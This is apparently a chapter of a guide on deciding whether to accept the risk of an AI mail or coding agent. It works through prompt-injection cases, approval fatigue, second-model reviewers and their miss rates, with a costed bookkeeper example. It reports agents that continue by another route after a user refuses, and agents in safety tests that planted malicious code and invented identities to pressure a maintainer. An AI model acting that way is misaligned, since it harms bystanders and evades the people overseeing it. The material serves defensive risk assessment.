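The 19 attacks that beat SIEVE in the main test have the same cause. In one, the user told the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event, but an attacker had replaced the event's description with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. Nothing else the agent could see showed the original description. Liang and colleagues point out that even the user might not have been able to tell that it had changed, so asking her wouldn't necessarily have helped.

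Checks can interfere much less if they cover only a few sensitive things. *LivePI* (2026) describes a defence with seven rules written for its test environment, covering resources such as digital wallet credentials. No attack succeeded against it in the designers' tests. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, the defence sent 0.89 per cent of cases for review and blocked 0.11 per cent. The designers knew what needed protecting when they wrote the rules, and an inventory of tools is meant to give an owner the same knowledge.

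### Why people approve almost everything

An approval prompt pauses the agent and asks the user to allow its next action. She knows what she wants better than any software does, but her approval is a useful check only if she reads and understands the prompt.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most of these requests are harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too. The approval rate is therefore weak evidence of *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many.

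An experiment described in the August article is better evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains that fall, but not why about five in six testers did not refuse the command early in a session.

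The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making automatic review the default. Human approval did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked roughly 60 per cent of the seven. They saw only 18 prompts, and the actions, such as spending money or deleting something, were easier to understand than a programmer's commands.

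The wording of an approval prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and people's files, and 31 of them involved prompts that didn't tell the user enough. For example, a command to run a setup script can look routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The mail assistant can do better by showing her the recipient and full text of a reply, although she may still miss data hidden in invisible characters.

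A refusal doesn't always stop the agent either, since it may pursue the same end with a different command. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

People seem to review plans more carefully than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests, though some of those rejections are presumably about the plan's quality rather than safety. Approving a plan protects the user only if software holds the agent to it, because the agent may read a planted instruction afterwards.

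### Asking only about irreversible actions

An agent can reduce the number of prompts by asking only when a mistake would be hard to undo. Suppose the mail assistant reads 60 messages, archives 40 and answers 20. Asking about every action would take 120 prompts, while asking only before it sends an email would take 20.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs. By default, its agents can read records and edit the user's project files freely, but must ask before submitting a job or changing files elsewhere. The restriction on changing other files exists partly because an agent that could edit its own settings might remove its own limits.

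*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a similar rule on agents that a user had wrongly accused of a mistake. These agents often undid correct work. When software held back destructive actions until the agent pointed to evidence or the user confirmed again, the rate of this over-correction fell from 41.9 to 11.9 per cent. The test was about mistakes, so it doesn't show how well the rule works against an attacker.

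The rule depends on sorting actions correctly, and some that look harmless, such as opening a web page, can't be undone.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful, either. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than the group asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved most of the unwanted actions when the prompts appeared. The groups differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show why this happened.

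### Letting a second model decide

A developer can also have another model review actions in the user's place. *Safety Sentry* (2026) describes a reviewer that lets clearly safe actions through, refuses harmful ones and asks the user about the rest.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the reviewer looks only at actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

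Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything it has read, so an attacker's text can't reach the reviewer directly and the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. In the first of two stages, a quick check flags anything doubtful, including 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower check then reconsiders the flagged actions. This second stage reduces false alarms to 0.4 per cent, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught. Among 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, the share missed rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

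The table compares the three approaches, mostly using the developers' own figures. The tests differ, so only the two results for Anthropic's planted commands are directly comparable.

| Approach | Interruptions | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | One for each action | 86.4% of planted commands (Anthropic's testers); roughly 40% of unwanted actions (Yan) |
| Ask only about irreversible ones | One for each such action | No comparable figure |
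| Let a second model decide | 3 in 10,000 actions in OpenAI's example | 11% of the same planted commands, 17% of real cases of overreach and 5.7% of artificial data thefts (Anthropic); 9.7% of artificial overreach and 0.7% of artificial injections (OpenAI) |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly thought the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of changes, for example, may not mean that it can overwrite their history. An independent test that concentrated on such vague requests, reported in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, found that Claude Code's automatic mode missed 81 per cent of the risky actions, partly because more than a third of all actions never reached the reviewer. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was deliberately hard, so the figure isn't an everyday error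 rate, but it shows how much worse a reviewer can do when the user's wishes are unclear. Yan's study, which used everyday tasks, found automatic review slightly less effective than approving every action, in contrast to Anthropic's experiment.

OpenAI's reviewer also performed worse in outside testing than in OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 per cent of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's automatic review. The review therefore reduced successful attacks by about two thirds, whereas it caught 99.3 per cent of artificial injections in OpenAI's tests. However, the two sets of tests used different kinds of attack, Anthropic paid for the comparison and competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

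None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review. But without it, an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance accounts for most of this result. Both companies say that automatic review doesn't guarantee security.

### When a safeguard adds to the harm

Schneier's fourth step is to ask what new risks a safeguard causes. A well-documented risk of approval prompts is that they drive people to switch protection off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports, and in 80 of them the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Some of these users had turned off all prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

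The reports don't show how many of these users would have worked without prompts anyway. But bypassing prompts is widespread. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Many other users keep the prompts but have made exceptions that allow almost any command. Trębacz and colleagues found similarly broad exceptions at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox.

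Automatic review removes much of the temptation, but people can come to rely on it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people who oversee AI systems often trust them more than they should. Users also check less often. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This makes it far more useful for long jobs, but it can also lengthen the detection time in Schwartau's condition, because a harmful action that the reviewer misses may go unnoticed for hours.

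Some users make up for this by watching the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can work for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. It works less well for a mail assistant, which may have sent the email before its owner interrupts.

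## Deciding which risk to accept

Safeguards reduce the risk of using an agent, but its owner still has to decide whether to accept the risk that remains. She can usually choose among several designs, each with a different mix of tools, limits and approvals that affects both how useful the agent is and how much risk is left. Two simple rules can guide the decision, though they sometimes lead to different choices.

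### Highest net value, or a ceiling on the worst loss

One rule is to pick the design with the highest net value, which is

yearly benefit − (attempts × success rate × loss)

Suppose an agent's help is worth $5,000 a year. Ten attacks reach it each year, 1 per cent of them succeed, and each success costs $20,000. The average yearly loss is $2,000, so the agent's net value is $3,000 a year.

This rule puts the owner's time and her losses in the same units, so she can see when a safeguard costs more than it saves. It works whether attacks arrive one at a time or all at once, because the average number of successful attacks is the same. It suits a company that runs hundreds of agents and can pay for an occasional loss. But the rule treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $40,000 as equal to a certain loss of $400. An owner with $15,000 in savings can pay $400 every year, but a single $40,000 loss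 would put her out of business.

Under the other rule, the owner names a loss she could not bear, sets a ceiling on the yearly chance of it that she will accept, and rejects any design that exceeds that ceiling. The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives this chance if the attempts are independent. Even if they aren't, the chance can't exceed n × p.

A ceiling on losses protects the owner from ruin, and she can set it before she has seen any product, so enthusiasm for a new assistant can't influence it. But the number is somewhat arbitrary, losses below it don't count at all, and it gives her no basis for choosing between two designs that both pass. She can therefore use both rules, rejecting the designs above the ceiling and then taking the one with the highest net value from the rest. If none passes, she does the work herself.

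### A bookkeeper's mail assistant

A bookkeeper works alone for 40 clients, who email her invoices, tax records and questions. She works 46 weeks a year and values her time at $50 an hour, so saving one hour a week with an AI assistant is worth $2,300 a year to her. She is considering four designs for the assistant. All the figures are invented.

| Design | What the assistant does | Hours saved a week | Yearly benefit | Success rate | Loss |
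|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Full access | Reads her mail and client files, and sends replies by itself | 5 | $11,500 | 2% | $40,000 |
| B. Approval | The same, but she approves each message before it goes | 4 | $9,200 | 0.5% | $40,000 |
| C. Drafts only | Writes drafts; she adds attachments and bank details and sends them herself | 3 | $6,900 | 0.1% | $5,000 |
| D. Chatbot | Works on text she pastes in after removing names and figures | 1 | $2,300 | Taken as zero | None |

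With A, an attacker could make the assistant email clients new bank details in her name and send him their tax records. She estimates that repaying the clients and dealing with the leak would cost $40,000. The loss is the same with B, because a message she approves in a hurry does as much damage as one she never saw. With C, the attacker can still get a false statement into a draft, such as a wrong filing deadline. If she doesn't notice the error, the penalties and her time come to $5,000. The risk with D is small compared with the others, but not zero, because she may forget to remove a name.

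Suppose 20 attempts reach her in a year. With A, 2 per cent succeed, for an average of 0.4 successful attacks and a loss of $16,000 a year. A's net value is −$4,500, so the most useful design is worse than having no assistant. The net value is $5,200 for B, $6,800 for C and $2,300 for D. C is best, although it saves her two hours a week less than A.

The ranking changes when there are fewer attempts. Each attempt costs her an average of $800 with A, $200 with B and $5 with C. A starts $2,300 ahead of B, but that lead shrinks by $600 with each attempt, so A is best below about 3.8 attempts a year. B is then better than C up to about 11.8 attempts, and D becomes better than C only at 920.

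| Design | Net value at 2 attempts | At 8 | At 20 | Yearly chance of a $40,000 loss at 2 attempts | At 8 | At 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9,900 | $5,100 | −$4,500 | 3.96% | 14.9% | 33.2% |
| B | $8,800 | $7,600 | $5,200 | 0.9975% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| C | $6,890 | $6,860 | $6,800 | None | None | None |
| D | $2,300 | $2,300 | $2,300 | None | None | None |

Suppose a $40,000 loss would ruin her, and she will accept at most a 1 per cent chance of one in any year. At two attempts, A has the highest net value but far exceeds that limit, while B just meets it. Choosing B over A costs her $1,100 a year in net value and makes ruin about a quarter as likely.

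A third attempt would raise B's chance of ruin to 1.5 per cent, which is above the ceiling, and leave her with C. The ceiling limits B to two attempts a year, whereas the first rule would allow it for up to 11. To use B at 11 attempts, she would have to accept a 5.4 per cent chance of ruin each year, or about one in 19. B only just passes at two attempts, which shouldn't reassure her much, because she can't estimate a success rate to the nearest hundredth of a per cent.

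### The number she knows least

She can time her work for a month and know the benefit to within perhaps a fifth. If all the benefits were a fifth higher, the points where the best design changes would move modestly, from 3.8 and 11.8 attempts to 4.6 and 14.2. She can estimate the loss from her clients' accounts. Developers publish attack success rates, but for different set-ups and attacks.

She has almost no information about the number of attempts, because the published searches for injections cover the public web, not private mail. Both two and 20 are plausible. Under the first rule, she would choose A if the number were two and C if it were 20. Her choice therefore depends on the input she knows least about, and measuring the others more precisely wouldn't help.

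She must also count only the kind of attempt that the success rate describes. In a year, her mailbox might receive 200 crude injections that a current model nearly always ignores and two that a skilled attacker has refined. If she multiplied all 202 by A's 2 per cent, she would expect about four disasters a year, which is an overestimate.

When she can't estimate the number of attempts, she can compare what each mistake would cost. Suppose she thinks anything up to 50 attempts is possible. If she chooses C and no attack comes, she earns $4,600 less than she would with A. If she chooses A and 50 attempts come, she is $35,150 worse off on average than with C. The worst mistake with B costs $7,450. C is the safest choice here because its value hardly depends on the number of attempts. If she could rule out more than 35 attempts, B's worst mistake would be smaller than C's.

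Starting with C also limits the bookkeeper's losses while she learns how the assistant behaves. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend deploying agents in phases, with access and autonomy increasing as the operator learns more. If five attempts reach her in three months, they cost her $25 on average with C and $4,000 with A. She can check the log for planted instructions before giving the assistant more freedom, although she will find only the ones she recognises.

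The calculation also leaves out the assistant's own mistakes. If A made mistakes costing $1,200 a year that her approval would have caught, its lead over B would shrink to $1,100 and disappear after 1.8 attempts.

### Low-risk tasks only

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, written by six agencies, avoids these estimates. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and, until security practices mature, to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

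Clients' tax records are sensitive, so this advice rules out A, B and C, and leaves the bookkeeper with D. On her figures, D leaves her $4,500 a year worse off than C at 20 attempts, and $6,500 worse off than B at two attempts. That is a high price for someone who has already limited her assistant to drafts.

The advice is easier to defend for the readers it mainly addresses, who work in government, critical infrastructure and industry. An electricity company could lose far more than $40,000, and nobody knows how many skilled attackers are interested in it. A rule based on the sensitivity of the data still works when the likelihood of an attack is unknown. The agencies seem to expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks, because their guidance also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions.

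The bookkeeper could also follow the advice for part of her work by opening a second mailbox for appointments and letting an agent run it without access to any client's records. The agencies suggest considering whether an organisation needs a repetitive process at all. If most of her email is receipts, an ordinary upload form might save her two hours a week without a language model having to read anything. That would be worth $4,600 a year, twice as much as the chatbot.

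### When to refuse

David C of the NCSC suggests refusing a use when the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He doesn't give a number, so in effect each owner has to set her own ceiling. With a ceiling of 1 per cent, the bookkeeper would refuse A if she expected even one attempt a year, and B if she expected three or more.

He also wants the people who own the risk to know that they can't buy a product that removes it. This matters for small businesses, whose owners may assume that a vendor's "injection protection" has removed the risk.

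The NCSC gave another reason for refusal in May 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, it considers an agent unready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain what the agent does. This can be read as requiring that the owner be able to see what the agent did and stop it before the damage spreads. That reading is more workable than a literal one, which would exclude every agent because nobody can fully explain why a language model wrote one sentence and not another. A fails this test because its replies are sent before the bookkeeper can read the log. B and C pass, provided she reads what she approves or sends. The test is useful because its result doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

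David C passes on a stricter idea from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. A client may see his own file, so the assistant could open that file, but no other client's, when answering him. When answering a stranger, it could use little more than the price list. This would stop a planted message from reaching other clients' files, but the assistant couldn't answer the occasional question that involves two clients, such as one about a loan between them.

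### Releasing an agent with a known failure rate

OpenAI and Anthropic release agents knowing that some attacks will succeed, and leave much of the decision about which risks to accept to their customers. A good argument for this is that customers differ in how much loss they can tolerate, and that a developer that waited until no attacks succeeded would probably never release an agent.

If a new model cut all the attack success rates in the bookkeeper's example to a tenth, A would be the best option on average up to 38 attempts a year. At 20 attempts, its net value would be $9,900, so full access would now be worth having on average. But the chance of a $40,000 loss would still be 3.9 per cent, which is above her ceiling, so she would choose B. These results are nearly the same as the old model's at two attempts, because a tenfold improvement in resistance has about the same effect as a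 tenfold drop in attacks.

A published success rate is also only one of the four inputs. It doesn't show how many attacks to expect or what her clients' records are worth. She would have a much better reason to choose A if its developer promised to cover the $40,000 than if it published a more precise success rate.

### When protection costs more than it saves

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, came to the question from the user's side. People who ignore security advice have a reputation for laziness, but Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that they are often right. Advice costs everyone effort every day, while its benefit goes only to the few who would otherwise have become victims. He proposed that advice is worth following only if

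cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × harm

One of his examples is the advice to check web addresses for signs of fraud. He used an estimate that such fraud caught 0.37 per cent of users a year, and assumed that each victim wasted ten hours sorting it out. That averages 2.2 minutes per user a year. Checking addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so the advice would waste 164 times as much time as the fraud, even if it worked perfectly. He also found no evidence that browser warnings about faulty security certificates had ever saved anybody.

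The same reasoning applies to the bookkeeper's approvals, which take an hour a week, or $2,300 a year, and reduce her average loss by $600 for each attempted attack. With two attempts a year, she would spend $2,300 to avoid losing $1,200, so by Herley's condition she would be right to refuse them. With 20, she would avoid losing $12,000, and the approvals would be worthwhile. The answer therefore depends on how common attacks are. Herley wanted an estimate of how many people become victims before anyone designed advice for them, and nobody yet has a good estimate for agents.

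He also objected to arguing from the worst case. If an attack harms one user in 100 a year, the worst case is 100 times the average harm. For example, with B at two attempts, the worst case is $40,000 and the average is about $400. His objection is a fair criticism of guidance that describes frightening scenarios without estimating their likelihood.

However, the average was a better guide to the losses Herley studied than it is to the bookkeeper's. The losses in Herley's study were mostly a few hours of someone's time, or money that a bank refunded. American rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if she reported it within two days of discovering it. The bookkeeper's losses could include a copied tax return, which nobody can get back.

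Herley added that he wasn't encouraging readers to ignore security advice. He wanted advisers to set priorities and drop advice that no longer helps. For the bookkeeper, that could mean starting with a cheap measure, such as writing to all her clients once to say that she will never change her bank details by email. This would take an hour, or $50. If it lowered the loss in B from $40,000 to $30,000, it would save an average of $50 per attempt, so a single attempt would pay for it. Unlike the approvals, it would also need no further attention from her.

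### When someone else bears the loss

So far the bookkeeper has counted only what a loss would cost her. Her clients may also lose time, privacy and sleep without being compensated. Suppose these losses add $60,000 to the harm from a successful attack on A or B. If she includes them, A is best only up to 1.5 attempts a year instead of 3.8, and B up to 4.6 instead of 11.8.

Counting the clients' losses doesn't give her their permission. Because she saves the hours while they take on some of the risk, a client could reasonably refuse even when the total benefit is larger than the total risk, particularly if her fees stay the same.

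She knows who her clients are, so she can ask for their consent. For that consent to be meaningful, a client needs to know what the assistant reads, what it can do and who runs it. He also needs a real alternative, such as having her keep his messages in a folder the assistant can't open. If three of the 40 clients refuse, C loses only about $520 of its yearly benefit, so she has little excuse for not asking.

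Other correspondents are harder to ask. A client's employee may email her about his sick pay without knowing that she uses an assistant, and the assistant may read the message before she can tell him. She can't accept the risk for him as she can for herself. The best she can do is keep the most personal messages away from the assistant and choose a design that has little power to harm him, which is another reason to prefer C.

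A breach at a supplier shows how far such losses can spread. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes an attack in August 2026 on Beacon, whose software more than 1,000 charities and other organisations use to manage their contacts. An intruder probably downloaded all the customers' data, which was likely to include personal details of donors and people the charities help. Most of these people probably had no say in whether a charity used Beacon. The company held two recognised security certifications, and the charities may well have chosen it carefully.

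Agents sometimes endanger people who have no connection with their owners. ICAEW also reports that agents in tests by the UK AI Security Institute tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who caught the attempt. The testers had switched off safeguards and left the agents free to use the internet, so ordinary users are unlikely to see such behaviour. But the maintainer had never agreed to take part, and no owner could ask everyone an unrestricted agent might contact, so laws and public bodies have to set the limits on such risks.

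American government agencies have a formal procedure for accepting risks to others. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, explains that a federal system can't operate until a senior official has judged the risk acceptable, including the risk to individuals, other organisations and the country. Only this official can accept the risk, though a deputy may do the preparatory work. The official can't be the system's owner, because of the conflict of interest. If the system handles personal information, a senior privacy official reviews the documents first.

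This procedure relies on a named person who answers for the decision and doesn't run the system, rather than on each citizen's consent. A company can copy it by giving the decision to someone other than the head of the department that wants the agent. New Business, which reproduces the NCSC's advice from May 2026, adds that the people responsible for an agent need both the power and an incentive to step in. The bookkeeper can't separate the roles because she is the only person in her company, but she can ask another accountant to check her reasons for wishful thinking.

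The law may also limit which risks a business can accept. In the United States, the Safeguards Rule requires financial institutions to protect customers' information, and it can apply to accountancy firms. According to eCFR's *§ 314.4 Elements*, a firm must assess its risks in writing and set out how it will reduce or accept them. It must also choose suppliers that can protect the data, bind them by contract to do so and review them periodically. The Tax Adviser's *Complying with the Safeguards Rule for information security* puts the threshold for the written assessment at 5,000 customers, so a bookkeeper with 40 clients would fall well below it even if the rule applies to her. Journal of Accountancy's *How the FTC Safeguards Rule may affect your CPA firm* lists several other exemptions for small firms, but overseeing suppliers isn't among them. § 314.4 doesn't require a firm to ask customers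 before accepting a risk to their data.

### Writing the decision down

A written acceptance of a risk can be short. In it, the owner records what she expects, so that she can tell later whether she was wrong, and she has to state the risk in words that a client could read.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use a drafts-only mail assistant from 1 December 2026 |
| Benefit | About three hours a week |
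| Access | Mail and files of 37 clients; three declined |
| Actions it can't take | Sending, attaching, deleting, opening links |
| Remaining risk | A false statement gets into a letter and she misses it. Cost: up to $5,000. Yearly chance: about 5% if 50 attempts reach her |
| Least certain estimate | The number of attempts |
| Risk she won't accept | More than a 1% yearly chance of losing $40,000 |
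| Conditions | She types all bank details herself and reads the log every Friday |
| How to stop it | Remove its access in the mail account's settings |
| Accepted by | The bookkeeper, after another accountant had read this page |
| Ends | 1 June 2027, or earlier if something below happens |

The conditions resemble the terms that a federal official can attach to an authorisation. NIST expects someone to keep checking that the system's owner follows those terms. This practice is worth copying because if she accepts a risk on the condition of a weekly check and then stops checking, the real risk is no longer the one she accepted. The page should include the instruction for stopping the assistant because she may need it in a hurry. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC, in its interim advice of August 2026, told organisations to make sure they could halt an agent immediately.

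### What reopens the decision

An end date prompts her to account for gradual changes, such as a growing number of clients. Four kinds of event should make her reconsider sooner, because each can change a figure in the calculation.

A new tool mainly changes the loss from a successful attack. Suppose the vendor adds a button that attaches client files to drafts, and a leaked file could cost her $40,000. If the success rate stays at 0.1 per cent, C's net value at 20 attempts falls only from $6,800 to $6,100, which is still higher than B's. But the yearly chance of a $40,000 loss rises from zero to 2 per cent, twice her ceiling. She would hardly notice this added risk if she looked only at net value. She can leave the button switched off, or accept it only if she is confident that no more than ten attempts a year will reach her.

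A new model may raise or lower the success rate of attacks, and perhaps change the benefit. It may also make different mistakes. The provider of a hosted assistant can replace the model without asking her, so she needs to read the provider's release notes or choose a service that lets her stay on one version for a while.

An incident is evidence about all her estimates. With C at 20 attempts, she expects a successful attack about once in 50 years. If one happens in the first year, she may have been unlucky, but more likely there were more attempts than she thought, or they were more effective. She should stop the assistant until she knows which. An incident at the provider, or at another firm with the same assistant, is also evidence, because the same text may work on hers.

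A year without incidents proves much less. With A at 20 attempts, she would lose $4,500 a year on average, yet two years out of three would pass without a successful attack. After a quiet year, she might well conclude that full access was safe and give the assistant more to do. She may also have missed an attack, since copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

A change of terms can affect who sees the data and how long the provider keeps it. Her clients agreed to the old terms, so she has to tell them about the new ones and give them another chance to refuse. If she can't wait for their answers, she can disconnect the assistant until she has them, which adds three hours to her work each week.
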